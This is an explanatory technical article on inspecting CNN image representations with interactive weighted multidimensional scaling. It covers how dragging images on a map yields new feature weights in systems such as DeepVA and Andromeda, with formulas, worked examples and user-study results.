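# Inspecting and steering CNN image representations by grouping images on an interactive map

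## What is a CNN's image representation, and why inspect it by arranging pictures?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a result, typically the name of an object, from the pixels of an image. By its last step, the network has reduced the image to a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. This list, usually called the feature vector, is the network's representation of the image, and each number in it is a feature. Photographs of similar things tend to have similar feature vectors, so programmers often remove the last step of a trained network and use the vectors for other tasks, such as searching or sorting a collection.

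In *DeepVA* (2020), Bian, Wenskovitch and North of Virginia Tech used these lists to lay out pictures on a two-dimensional map, and several later systems follow the same design. A user drags some pictures into groups, and the system computes which features need more weight for the groups to hold, then redraws the map with the new weights. These systems are mainly meant to help people make sense of image collections, but the process also bears on which of the network's features, if any, correspond to a property that a person can see, such as whether a deer has antlers.

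### From pixels to 512 numbers

Most of this work uses ResNet-18, the smallest of five networks that He, Zhang and colleagues described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

The basic operation uses a filter, a small grid of numbers that is three by three in most layers of ResNet-18. The filter slides across the image, and at each stop the program multiplies the filter's numbers by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a filter with negative numbers in its left column and positive ones in its right column gives large sums at vertical edges where the image changes from dark to bright, left to right. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel, which records where a pattern occurs in the image and how strongly. An algorithm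 sets the filters' numbers during training, so nobody has to design them by hand. It compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts the numbers in every filter a little to reduce the errors. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection.

Each layer applies many filters to its input, and the next layer's filters work on the resulting stack of channels instead of on pixels. Later layers can therefore detect patterns made of earlier patterns. In the usual account, which *DeepVA* repeats, edges combine into motifs, motifs into parts, and parts into objects.

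As the patterns grow more complex, the grids get coarser. The first layer of ResNet-18 produces 64 channels of 112 by 112 values. The next four stages have 64 channels of 56 by 56, 128 of 28 by 28, 256 of 14 by 14 and finally 512 of 7 by 7. He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever the height and width of the grid halved, to keep the amount of computation per layer the same. (The "residual" in the network's full name refers to shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. They make deep networks easier to train and play no further part here.)

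After the last stage, average pooling replaces the 49 values in each of the 512 channels with their average, leaving 512 numbers. A final layer, the classifier, then computes a score for each of the 1,000 categories as a weighted sum of these numbers. The category with the highest score is the network's answer. ResNet-18's answer was wrong on about 28 per cent of the ImageNet validation images.

Without the classifier, the network outputs the 512 averages. *Explainable interactive projections of images* (Han, Faust and colleagues, 2023) uses them as the feature vector for its map. Each position in the vector corresponds to one channel, so d_244 is the average of the same channel for every image.

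*Network In Network* (2013), the paper that proposed this averaging, lists as an advantage that it "sums out the spatial information", so an object in the upper left corner gives much the same average as one in the lower right. But averaging also removes the difference between a weak, widespread response and a strong, local one. A channel with the value 1 in all 49 cells has the same average as a channel with 49 in a single cell and zero elsewhere, so a faint texture across the whole picture and one small, sharp detail can produce the same feature.

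### Why the numbers are hard to read

Unlike a spreadsheet column, feature d_244 has no heading, only a position in the list, and ResNet-18's training does not require it to match anything people have a word for. *Network In Network* fed each average directly into the final comparison of categories, which tied each channel to one category. ResNet-18 has a classifier in between and fewer features than categories, so one category can draw on many features and one feature can count towards many categories.

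Single channels also tend to mix unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) deals with polysemantic channels, which give high values for several unrelated concepts. The usual techniques for picturing what a channel detects work badly on them because those techniques target one concept at a time. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports the same for individual units of neural networks in general, and adds that a network may represent distinctions people have no words for.

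None of this makes the features a closed book. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matched the units of several image networks with named concepts by computer. Textures and colours were relatively more common in the lower layers, and animals and objects in the higher ones. In one last layer, 146 units matched "dog" best, 34 "insect", 32 "food" and 31 "bird". So a researcher can attach names to features, given a stock of candidate concepts and a procedure for testing them. The 146 units for "dog" are a warning, though, against expecting one feature per concept. (ImageNet has more than a hundred categories of dog, which probably explains part of that number.)

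### A map on which near means similar

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns the 512 numbers into an arrangement of pictures, so that a person can look at them instead of trying to read the numbers. The method is older than CNNs and works on any set of items, as long as there is a distance for every pair. For example, it can draw a map of cities from a table of the distances between them.

The distance between two images is computed from their feature vectors. It is small if their 512 numbers are nearly the same and large if many of the numbers differ greatly. A collection of 80 photographs has 3,160 pairs, and MDS searches for 80 positions on a flat surface so that the distances between them match the distances between the feature vectors as closely as possible. An exact match usually doesn't exist, because two dimensions can't preserve every set of distances possible in 512, so the map,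 or projection, is the closest match the program finds.

Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction*, sum up how to read such a map as "proximity ≈ similarity". Only the distances carry information. The map fits the data just as well upside down or mirrored, so "left" and "up" mean nothing in particular. But Wang and colleagues observed that novices using a map of this type often wanted to assign a property to each axis.

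Plain MDS on feature vectors treats all 512 features alike, so the map may reflect similarities that are of no use to the person looking at it. Leman, House and colleagues (2013) point out in *Visual to Parametric Interaction (V2PI)* that any MDS map is hard to interpret if the distance has little to do with the user's problem. Weighted multidimensional scaling (WMDS) deals with this by giving each feature a non-negative weight that sets how much the feature counts in the distance, so different weights give different maps of the same pictures.

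A user might have 80 photographs of dogs and be interested in their collars. The first map, drawn with equal weights, puts the terriers on one side and the retrievers on the other. She drags four dogs with collars, all of different breeds, into one corner and four without collars into the opposite corner. The system then computes new weights from these eight pictures and redraws all 80.

If most of the other dogs with collars now lie near the first corner, the feature vectors contain something that varies with collars, and the user can look for it in the features whose weights rose most. It could be the collar itself, or a carpet if the dogs with collars happen to be indoors. If the new map still groups the dogs mainly by breed, the weights that the system found do not bring out collars. The user then has some reason to suspect that the network's 512 numbers contain little information about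 collars, at least in a form that reweighting can bring out. Either way, she has tested the representation without knowing what any single number stands for.

### From sliders to dragging

The idea of dragging data points to change a model comes from statistical graphics and originally had nothing to do with neural networks. In earlier programs, users changed a map by adjusting the model's settings, often with one slider for each column of the data. Endert, Han and colleagues (2011), in *Observation-level Interaction with Statistical Models for Visual Analytics*, objected that this requires expertise in the model and becomes unworkable as the number of columns grows. They proposed that users move the data points, or observations, and leave the settings to the software. They distinguished exploratory moves, in which the user drags a point to see how the others respond, from expressive moves,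 in which the user places two points together to indicate that they are alike and the model adjusts its weights to match.

One of their examples used 1997 figures on schools in the US states, with seven variables such as spending per pupil and average score in the SAT, a college admission test. The first map showed no structure. The analyst dragged apart two states whose scores were expected to differ, and the new map had two clusters, which matched high and low SAT scores. The percentage of pupils who took the test accounted for the clusters, but spending did not. The analyst learned this by moving two points, but she needed named variables to check the clusters against.

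Two years later, Leman and colleagues generalized the scheme as "visual to parametric interaction", in which the user makes a change on the screen and the software translates it into new values for the model's parameters. They object to sliders partly because a user can try every setting of one slider but not every combination of two or more. With multiple sliders, someone who does not understand the mathematics can only hope that a given adjustment expresses what they mean.

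The wider term for such techniques is semantic interaction. Dowling, Wenskovitch and colleagues set three conditions for it in *A Bidirectional Pipeline for Semantic Interaction*: the user manipulates the display directly, the tool infers the user's intent from those actions and updates a model to match, and the purpose is to help the user make sense of the data. A slider doesn't qualify because the program uses its value directly, without having to infer what the user meant.

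Andromeda, a program that Self and colleagues built at Virginia Tech for people without training in statistics, lets users explore data in tables both by moving sliders and by dragging items. Its standard demonstration uses a table of animals with columns such as Size, Speed and Furry. *Evaluating Differences in Insights from Interactive Dimensionality Reduction Visualizations* (Taylor, Kodali and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a user drags the squirrel next to the Siamese cat and, some way off, the elephant next to the blue whale. Andromeda computes new weights, and the slider for Furry jumps up. The user may have been thinking of size, but can immediately see which weights changed and correct them by hand.

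Taylor and colleagues also gave different versions of Andromeda to 152 students in a statistics course. Students who had only the sliders tended to write about variables and weights, while those who could only drag items wrote more about particular animals and which were similar or far apart. Everyone in a class section received the same version, so differences between sections may explain some of this. Still, the result is what one would expect, because sliders direct attention to the variables and dragging directs it to the items.

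Photographs have no columns of this sort. Pixels make poor columns because, as Han and colleagues point out, the same pixel has an arbitrary meaning from one image to the next. It may be fur in one photograph and sky in another, so raising its weight has no consistent effect. CNN features work better because each one, such as d_244, is the output of the same filter for every image. DeepVA kept Andromeda's method but replaced the table with the 512 features of ResNet-18.

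The sliders then no longer had meaningful names. A user who wants to sort animals by size can move the Size slider, but a user who wants to sort deer by antlers has no way to guess that d_244 is the slider to move. For this reason, Lin, Faust and North (2024) argue in *ImageSI* that setting weights by hand works only if the features are interpretable. In Andromeda, users can interpret the map from the slider names. DeepVA kept its sliders but used them differently. After dragging has raised a feature's weight, the user can raise it further with the slider and infer what the feature represents from how the pictures rearrange themselves.

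### Sorting pictures or studying the network

Most authors in this line of work want to help people organise images. Han and colleagues say they became interested in maps because they wanted to support people who work with image collections, and their collaborators in plant science sort photographs of edamame pods. Lin and colleagues want a map that suits the user's task. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Drag, Infer, Reproject*, use a language model to name the property the user is grouping by, and evaluate their system by how well the pictures cluster.

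*DeepVA* presents interpreting the network as "a side benefit": a user who knows the subject of the pictures can discover what the "mysterious" features stand for, which could help researchers who build networks. The paper's experiments measure whether a user can get the map to show a given concept and how many interactions that takes, not how well the user interprets the features.

The two aims call for different standards of success. Someone sorting photographs of dogs can use a map that separates dogs with collars from dogs without them based on the carpets in the pictures, as long as the right pictures end up together. But someone who concludes from the same map that the network has a feature for collars is mistaken. When no set of weights produces the desired groups, Lin and colleagues retrain the network until its feature vectors fit them. This is reasonable for a user who wants to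 sort pictures, but a researcher who wanted to know what the original network represents would then be studying a different network, and may miss the fact that the original features did not support the grouping.

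## How do dragged images become new feature weights and a new projection?

Dragging images triggers the same calculation whether the user wants to sort pictures or study the network. WMDS produces a map from the feature weights. When the user moves images on that map, inverse WMDS uses the moved images to compute new feature weights. The program then runs WMDS again on the whole collection with the new weights.

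### One round with deer and birds

*DeepVA* describes a session in which the researchers tried to organise a map of 100 photographs, half of deer and half of birds, by the concept "deer". The program first computes and stores the 512 features of each photograph. It does this only once, because nothing the user does later changes them.

Every feature starts with a weight of 1, and WMDS draws the first map from these equal weights. In this session, the first map already had a clear boundary between deer and birds, although both kinds of pictures had trees or grass in the background. The researchers dragged three deer to the top right and three other pictures far away from them, then clicked "Update". The program computed new weights from the positions of these six pictures and redrew the map of all 100.

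The new map had one cluster of deer and one of birds. At least three features, d_10, d_391 and d_511, now had higher weights. The researchers moved their sliders up and down and found that d_10 separated the deer from the other pictures, so they set its weight to the maximum and looked at the map again. If the map had been unsatisfactory, they could have dragged more pictures and clicked "Update" again.

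The program chose the weights to suit the six pictures the user dragged. As with the dogs' collars, the real test is how well those weights work on the other 94.

### How a weight changes a distance

Both halves of the calculation use a weighted distance between feature vectors. *DeepVA* defines it as

$$D_w(x_i, x_j) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k \,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$, $x_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for image $i$, and $p$ is the number of features (512 for ResNet-18). The weight of feature $k$ is $w_k \ge 0$, and $w$ is the list of all the weights.

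Suppose two photographs differ by 3 on one feature and by 4 on another, and have the same values on the other 510. With all weights at 1, the distance between them is the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. If the weight of the second feature drops to 0, that feature no longer counts toward the distance, which falls to 3 even though the photographs' features haven't changed.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number scales all distances equally, so the map changes size but not shape. Starting with weights of 1, as *DeepVA* does, therefore gives a map of the same shape as starting with 1/$p$, as Leman and colleagues do. *DeepVA* normalises the features before it computes distances, because otherwise a feature that runs from 0 to 10 would dominate one that runs from 0 to 1, even if both had the same weight.

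Han and colleagues apply the weights at a different point. They multiply each feature by its weight first and then compute an ordinary distance between the results:

$$D_w(x_i, x_j) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{p} (w_k x_{ik} - w_k x_{jk})^2} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{p} w_k^2 \,(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2}$$

Han and colleagues square the weights in their sum, while *DeepVA* does not. If one feature has three times the weight of another, an equal difference counts three times as much in *DeepVA* and nine times as much in Han and colleagues' version. The two versions can still produce the same maps, apart from overall size, because any list of non-negative weights in one has a counterpart in the other. But anyone comparing published weights from the two systems has to square Han and colleagues' weights first.

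### From distances to positions

WMDS looks for positions on the map whose distances match the weighted distances as closely as possible. Wang and colleagues write out the version that Andromeda uses, which in the notation of this section is

$$\min_{y_1,\dots,y_n} \; \sum_{i<j} \big( \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert - D_w(x_i, x_j) \big)^2$$

There are $n$ images. Each $y_i$ is an image's position on the map, given by a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and $\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between two positions. The condition $i<j$ makes the sum include each pair of images once. For every pair, the program squares the difference between the distance on the map and the weighted distance. The sum of these squares is called the stress, and it is zero when the map reproduces every weighted distance exactly.

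Han and colleagues take the square root of the sum, which doesn't change where the minimum is. Leman and colleagues add up the absolute differences instead of their squares, so a few badly placed pairs have less influence on the result.

A rotated or mirrored map fits equally well, so a user may find it hard to compare the maps before and after an update. To help with this, Lin and colleagues rotate the map so that the direction in which the images spread out most is always vertical.

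### From positions back to weights

In WMDS the weights are known and the positions are unknown. Inverse WMDS swaps them. The user has fixed the positions of some images by dragging them, and the program looks for weights that would make the feature distances agree:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_p} \; \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in M}} \big( \lVert y_i^* - y_j^* \rVert - D_w(x_i, x_j) \big)^2$$

$M$ is the set of moved images, and $y_i^*$ is the position the user gave to image $i$. The bracketed expression is the same as before, but the sum includes only pairs in which the user has moved (or at least selected) both images, and the unknowns are now the $p$ weights.

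Leman and colleagues tested this step on a case with a known answer. Their data described 25 American cities by ten real variables, such as latitude, longitude, median income and divorce rate, and by 20 columns of random numbers added to make the task harder. With equal weights, the map looked nothing like the geography of the United States. They then placed five cities (Seattle, Los Angeles, Houston, Miami and New York) roughly as they lie on an ordinary map. From the ten distances between these cities, inverse WMDS gave longitude a weight of 0.52 and latitude 0.47, leaving 0.01 for the other 28 columns combined.

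That case was very favourable because two of the columns contained exactly what the user had in mind. A CNN's features may not match the user's concept so directly, and there are many more of them. The six pictures in the deer session supplied only 15 distances for 512 unknown weights, so quite different sets of weights may fit equally well. This makes it harder to infer a concept from a high weight.

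Han and colleagues use a normalised version of the objective. They divide the sum by the total of the squared feature distances and take the square root:

$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_p} \; \sqrt{ \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big( \lVert y_i^* - y_j^* \rVert - D_w(x_i, x_j) \big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} D_w(x_i, x_j)^2} }$$

Both sums again run over the moved images. The division turns the mismatch into a relative error. An error of 0.1 is serious if the feature distances are around 0.2 and hardly matters if they are around 10, but it counts the same in the plain sum. The division also penalises weights that merely shrink all the feature distances towards zero, because the denominator then shrinks too.

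Han and colleagues also rescale the weights to add up to 1, which keeps the feature distances roughly the same size from one update to the next. Otherwise, the weights could grow or shrink between updates for reasons unrelated to the images. Rescaling also makes the weights easier to read as shares, but when the weights are squared in the distance calculation, a share of 0.2 does not mean a fifth of the influence.

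If the user piles all the moved images on a single spot, every map distance is zero, so the two sums in the normalised formula are equal and the result is 1 whatever the weights. The program then has no basis for choosing one set of weights over another, so it needs some images close together and others further apart. Wang and colleagues explain that the original Andromeda required at least three images for a similar reason, since two images have only one distance between them and there is nothing to compare it with.

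The formula uses only distances, so a program can stand in for the user. In their simulations, Han and colleagues set the distance between two images to 0 if they belonged to the same class and √2 if they didn't, then gave these distances directly to inverse WMDS. One test used five classes of animal. At most three groups can be equally far from one another on a flat map, so the simulated distances separated the classes more cleanly than a real user could have by dragging images.

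The formulas don't specify how to find the best weights. Leman and colleagues used a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the mismatch. Observable's *andromeda js* (2022), a version of Andromeda that runs in a web browser, uses trial and error instead. It starts from equal weights, changes one feature's weight by a random amount, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and recomputes the stress. It keeps the change if the stress has fallen; otherwise it drops the change and tries the opposite direction next time. It takes bigger steps for features whose changes keep succeeding and smaller steps for those whose changes keep failing. It stops after 500 passes through all the features. Because the steps are random, the same drag can produce slightly different weights on different runs.

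### An example with four photographs

Suppose the network had only two features, one for antlers and one for forest, each with a value of 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. There are four photographs:

- A = (1, 1): a stag in a forest
- B = (1, 0): a stag in a meadow
- C = (0, 1): a hind in a forest
- D = (0, 0): a hind in a meadow

Each feature starts with a weight of 0.5. A and B differ only in the forest feature, so by *DeepVA*'s distance formula they are √0.5, or about 0.71, apart. A and D differ in both features, so they are √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 apart. The six distances form a square with A and D at opposite corners, which WMDS can draw without error.

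The user wants to sort by antlers. She puts A on top of B and C on top of D, with one unit between the two piles. Inverse WMDS has to find weights that produce these distances. The weights (1, 0) produce them exactly, with all the weight on the antlers feature and none on the forest feature.

| Pair | Differs in | Distance with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Distance set by the user | Distance with weights (1, 0) |
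|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | forest | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| A–C | antlers | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| A–D | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | antlers | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | forest | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The search would approach this answer in steps. The sum of squared mismatches between the third and fourth columns is about 1.17 with the old weights. It would fall to 0.42 with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and to zero with (1, 0). Under the formula of Han and colleagues, the first square would be smaller, with sides of 0.5 and diagonals of 0.71, but the final weights and distances would be the same, because squaring 1 or 0 doesn't change it.

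A fifth photograph, which the user has not moved, shows a hind at the edge of a wood and has the values (0, 0.4). On the first map it lay between C and D. With the new weights its distance to both is zero, so the new projection puts it at the same point as them, one unit from the stags. The projection places the remaining pictures of a real collection in the same way.

With all the weight on the antlers feature, the distance between two images is just the difference between their antlers values. The images can therefore only form a line, and a photograph with an antlers value of 0.5 would lie halfway between the piles. *DeepVA* reports a similar result. When the researchers turned d_244 up to its maximum, the deer lined up by how much antler they had, and with d_10 at its maximum, the images lined up by the concept "deer". Any single dominant feature should produce a line, whatever it stands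 for, so the information about the network is in the order of the images along that line.

### Moving a slider instead

The user can also skip the inverse step and set a weight directly with a slider in *DeepVA*. The program then only has to run WMDS with the new weight.

In the four-photograph example, raising the antlers weight from 0.5 to 1 and leaving the forest weight alone turns the square into a rectangle, 1 unit by 0.71. Lowering the forest weight to 0 then flattens the rectangle into two piles. This gives the same map as before, but the user has to know which slider to move.

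This is why users of *DeepVA* normally turn to the sliders only after dragging has brought up a few candidate features. When the user points at a picture, the program also marks its feature values on the sliders, so she can check whether a stag has a higher d_244 than a hind. Wang and colleagues later added the reverse to Andromeda. When the user points at a slider, each item on the map grows or shrinks according to its value for that feature, which shows how the feature varies across the collection without changing any weights.

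Lin and colleagues consider sliders useful only for interpretable features and left them out of their version. That seems right for someone who only wants to sort pictures, but a slider is a more direct way to find out what d_244 responds to, since it changes one feature while dragging may change all 512 at once.

### What the calculation assumes

Four assumptions are built into the formulas, and each limits what a user can express by dragging.

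The program uses only the distances between the moved images, which it treats as measures of dissimilarity. If the user rotated her whole arrangement by 90 degrees, the weights would be the same, so it doesn't matter which corner she picks for the stags. But the program uses every distance between moved images, including those she didn't think about. If she drops three stags loosely in one corner, it includes the gaps between them in the sum as if she had chosen them. This is one of several ways a drag can be ambiguous.

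The same feature weights apply to all the images. A user might think the background matters for birds, because it separates seabirds from woodland birds, but not for deer. She can't express this, because a weight that spreads the birds out by background will also spread out any deer whose backgrounds differ on that feature.

The formula adds up the differences feature by feature and has no separate weight for combinations of features, so changing the weights cannot produce some groupings even when the features contain the information needed to define them. Suppose the user of the four photographs wants to put A with D and B with C, so that one pile has the pictures with both antlers and forest or neither, and the other has the pictures with exactly one of the two. The photographs in each pile differ in both features, so no choice of weights can bring them closer together than photographs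 that differ in only one. If the weights have to add up to 1, the best fit is (0.5, 0.5), and the map after the update is the same square as at the start.

The same limit applies to less contrived concepts. Re-weighting can stretch or compress the space of feature vectors along each feature, but it cannot rotate the space, so no choice of weights can isolate a concept that corresponds to the difference between two features. *DeepVA* argues that simple weighting is still enough for a CNN because the features already represent high-level concepts. It supports this with three concepts, each of which it could link to a single feature. Three examples are weak evidence for a general claim about 512 features, but they do show that the restriction need not matter when a concept lines up with one feature.

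Finally, the network stays fixed. The user's drags change neither its filters nor the feature vectors, so every update uses the same 512 numbers per image. *DeepVA* warns that if the images are very different from those the network was trained on, the features may contain nothing that corresponds to the user's concept. Fine-tuning doesn't require the features to contain the concept already, because it changes the network itself. But a fixed network is useful for inspection, since whatever the new map brings out must already have been in the features.

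### Speed, scale and memory

In one example, Han and colleagues report that the new map of 60 edamame pod photographs appeared after about 25 seconds. That wait is tolerable after a minute spent dragging images, but too long for trying out ideas one after another.

WMDS compares every pair of images, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the collection: 1,770 pairs for 60 images, 44,850 for 300 and almost half a million for 1,000. Inverse WMDS considers only the moved images, but it has to adjust every feature weight. With 512 features, the trial-and-error search that Observable uses would need 256,000 trial changes per update, which makes it much less practical for a CNN than for a table with a few dozen columns. *DeepVA*, whose sessions used 100 images each, also lists scale as a limitation and says a full application would probably need thousands of features.

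Each update also starts afresh, because the inverse objective depends on the moved images' current positions and feature vectors but not on the previous weights. The browser version resets all weights to equal values before searching for new ones. For example, if the user has sorted the four photographs by antlers and then puts A on C and B on D, the new weights are (0, 1), and the map is sorted by forest and no longer by antlers.

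*DeepVA* describes repeated rounds as a way to make the distance function match the user's intent more and more accurately. With this objective, repeated rounds can only do this if the images moved in earlier rounds are again among the moved ones when the user clicks "Update". Since the program has redrawn the map, she may have to drag those images back into place first.

Leman and colleagues had allowed for a compromise. Their general scheme takes a weighted average of the newly learned weights and the previous ones:

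$$w_{\text{next}} = \rho \, w_{\text{learned}} + (1 - \rho) \, w_{\text{previous}}$$

The number $\rho$ (rho), between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest drag counts. In the cities example, $\rho$ is 1, which discards the previous weights entirely. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the user who sorts first by antlers and then by forest would get weights of (0.5, 0.5). These would restore the original square, with a separate corner for each combination of antlers and forest, which makes sense if she wanted both distinctions but would be irritating if she had changed her mind.

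Han and colleagues list their system's lack of memory as a limitation but also see an advantage in it. Their collaborators in plant science wanted to arrange the same 60 pods first by maturity and then by number of seeds, and a system that retained the first grouping would have interfered with the second. Lin and colleagues make the same point when they compare re-weighting with fine-tuning. A fine-tuned network keeps what it has learned from earlier drags, so contradictory instructions can degrade it, whereas a user of re-weighting can switch tasks without resetting anything.

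## How does the system know what a user means by moving an image?

The program's only evidence is which images the user moved or selected and where they are now. A user who drags an image across the map may want it away from its old neighbours, close to its new ones, or placed relative to a few particular images, and the movement can look the same in each case. *Toward Addressing Ambiguous Interactions and Inferring User Intent with Dimension Reduction* (Wenskovitch, Dowling and North, 2024) calls this the "with respect to what" problem.

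Nearly all the research on this question used Andromeda or related programs for tabular data, so the examples below use animal names, each with a row of labelled attributes, rather than photographs with CNN features.

### Zebra, giraffe and rabbit

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user drags the zebra from near the giraffe to near the rabbit. She means that a zebra is more like a rabbit than like a giraffe. But inverse WMDS works from the distances between moved or selected items, and the zebra alone provides no such distance. To express what she means, she also has to select the giraffe and the rabbit, although she doesn't want to move either of them.

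The program could instead use the zebra's distance to every other animal. This would take longer to compute and would include dozens of relationships she never thought about, such as how far the zebra now is from the dolphin.

The system could also infer which other images the user has in mind. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe a version of Andromeda that automatically selects the animal that was nearest to the dragged one before the move, and every animal within a set radius of where it is dropped. When a user dragged the beaver towards the whales, the program added the polar bear, which had been nearest to the beaver, and the blue and humpback whales. The user then selected the wolf by hand as an example of a land animal. She could also have deselected the polar bear, but only if she noticed that the program had included it.

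Andromeda's developers have worked for years on the gap between what users intend and what the program computes. Self, Vinayagam and North addressed it for WMDS in *Bridging the gap between user intention and model parameters*. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Designing and Evaluating Object-Level Interaction to Support Human-Model Communication in Data Analysis* (2016), describes a series of user studies, each of which exposed usability problems for the next design to solve. Wang and colleagues identified three remaining misunderstandings from earlier studies with novices. Users did not realise that they had to select every relevant animal, tried to read the map's axes as attributes, and expected to build or break up a cluster by moving only its members.

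### Showing which items count

Wang and colleagues make the selection visible by turning moved and selected animals orange in the foreground and fading all the others to grey in the background. While the user drags an animal, lines connect it to the other orange ones. The colour and arrowheads of each line show whether the user is moving that pair closer together or further apart.

The lines show relative change, because only relative distances matter to WMDS. For each pair of selected items, the program divides the new distance on the map by the old one, then divides the result by the average of these ratios over all selected pairs:

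$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\lVert y_i^* - y_j^* \rVert}{\lVert y_i - y_j \rVert}, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{\phi_{ij}}{\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the old position of item $i$, $y_i^*$ is the position the user gives it, and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average ratio. A value of $r_{ij}$ near 1 gives a green line without arrowheads. Much smaller values give a dark line with arrowheads pointing inwards, and much larger values give a yellow line with arrowheads pointing outwards.

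Suppose the giraffe, zebra and rabbit lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5, and the user drags the zebra to 4. The zebra's distance to the giraffe grows from 1 to 4, a ratio of 4, and its distance to the rabbit shrinks from 4 to 1, a ratio of 0.25. The distance between the giraffe and the rabbit doesn't change, so its ratio is 1. Dividing each ratio by their average, 1.75, gives relative changes of about 2.3, 0.14 and 0.57. The last value is below 1, so by this measure the giraffe and the rabbit have moved closer together, even though the user moved neither.

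Wang and colleagues tested the display with 69 second- and third-year students in a data science course. The original Andromeda was used by 33 students and the new version by 36. All had a short introduction to WMDS and the original program, but nobody told them about the changes. The students worked with a table of 49 animals and 85 attributes.

| Task | Correct with the original | Correct with the new display |
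|---|---|---|
| Make three clusters of two named animals each | 54.5% | 80.5% |
| Say which animals the program will use for the new map | 60.0% | 85.3% |
| Make one cluster of three named animals | 56.3% | 81.3% |

A typical mistake in the first task was dropping the deer next to the giant panda without selecting the panda. The average score rose from 58 to 79 per cent, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (one-sided p = 0.003).

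So a change to the display can prevent many of these errors without any training, though about one student in five still made them. An answer counted as correct if the student selected the right animals. The program can compute suitable weights only from a correct selection, but the study did not check whether the weights matched what the student had in mind.

### Reading the axes

Wang and colleagues added the feature that makes items grow or shrink when the user points at a slider for users who looked for an attribute along each axis. They tested it in a pilot study with eight students from several disciplines, giving it to four of them. The students had to find the animal with the highest value of an attribute, describe how an attribute's values were distributed, look for correlations between attributes, and explain the axes.

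People without the feature often pointed at the animals at the edge of the map one by one to read their values. This was slow, and one person missed the right animal. Another said they did not understand how to use the sliders until they had almost finished. People with the feature could find the highest value by looking for the largest circle.

Afterwards, all eight tried both versions and agreed that the new one made extreme values and correlations easier to find. They recognised that the axes did not simply stand for attributes, but none thought the feature had helped them understand what the axes meant. Eight people are too few to show much about how common these responses are.

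### Building and breaking up a cluster

The third misunderstanding is about the calculation. A user who wants the German shepherd, the otter and the dolphin to cluster will naturally drag the three together and click "Update". In the original Andromeda, they were still spread out on the new map.

This happened because the three distances had all shrunk by a similar proportion. If every distance between the moved animals halves, inverse WMDS can match the new distances by dividing all the weights by four, and the map keeps its shape. The program also needs information about which other distances should not shrink, but the user often has no particular ones in mind. The same problem occurs when she pulls a cluster apart, except that the distances grow.

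In the deer session from *DeepVA*, the researchers avoided this problem by also dragging three other pictures far away from the deer. Someone who doesn't know how the method works may not think to add this second group.

Wang and colleagues made the program provide it. If all the distances between the moved items have shrunk, the program infers that the user wants a cluster, and if all have grown, that she wants to break one up. In either case it picks three untouched items at random and includes the distances between them in the calculation:

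$$\min_{w} \left[ \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in M}} \big( \lVert y_i^* - y_j^* \rVert - D_w(x_i, x_j) \big)^2 + \sum_{\substack{\alpha<\beta \\ \alpha,\beta \in S}} \big( \lVert y_\alpha - y_\beta \rVert - D_w(x_\alpha, x_\beta) \big)^2 \right]$$

The first sum is the usual one over the moved items $M$. The second is over the random sample $S$, whose items keep their current positions. Lowering all the weights together no longer works, because it would also shrink the distances between sampled items. The formula leaves out the distances between moved and sampled items. For the dogs-and-dolphins example, the program randomly picked the sheep, the elephant and the Siamese cat, and the new map did show the cluster.

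The addition also lets users move just two items, which the original did not allow. The program treats such a move the same way, using three random items for comparison.

Wang and colleagues chose the number three after testing samples of 2 to 30 items. Larger samples took longer to compute and gave looser clusters, presumably because the user's few changes counted for less among many unchanged distances. They then simulated building and breaking up clusters of two to five animals, with 20 runs for each combination. On average, the animals in a new cluster ended up closer together than they had been, and closer than in the original program. Breaking up clusters also worked better than before, though the improvement was less clear when the animals were already far apart.

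The results were unstable, however. The same moved animals could form a tight cluster with one random sample and a poor one with another, and the researchers found no rule for choosing good samples. They suggest running the calculation several times and keeping the best result. That is sensible for producing a tidy map, but a user who wants to interpret the weights should also compare the runs, because a feature may have a high weight in only some of them.

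The class of 69 also provided some evidence on two-item moves. When asked to compare two animals, 27 of the 28 students who answered with the new version did so by dragging. With the original, 20 read the values off the sliders and six selected extra animals at random to meet the three-item minimum. Wang and colleagues take those six as a sign that random sampling agrees with how people think, but the students may just have been working around an error message.

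### Clusters as targets

Another approach, proposed by Wenskovitch and North in *Observation-Level Interaction with Clustering and Dimension Reduction Algorithms*, is to draw explicit clusters on the map so that the user has something definite to drag an item into. If she drags the grizzly bear across the border of a cluster of predators, the program can infer that the bear belongs with them, and she doesn't have to select the predators one by one.

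Castor, a prototype, updates the model's weights only when a user drags an image across a cluster border. It treats such a drag as expressive and a drag within a cluster as exploratory. This prevents some accidental updates, but it also means that a user can't split a cluster by dragging half of its images to the left and half to the right, because those drags stay within the cluster.

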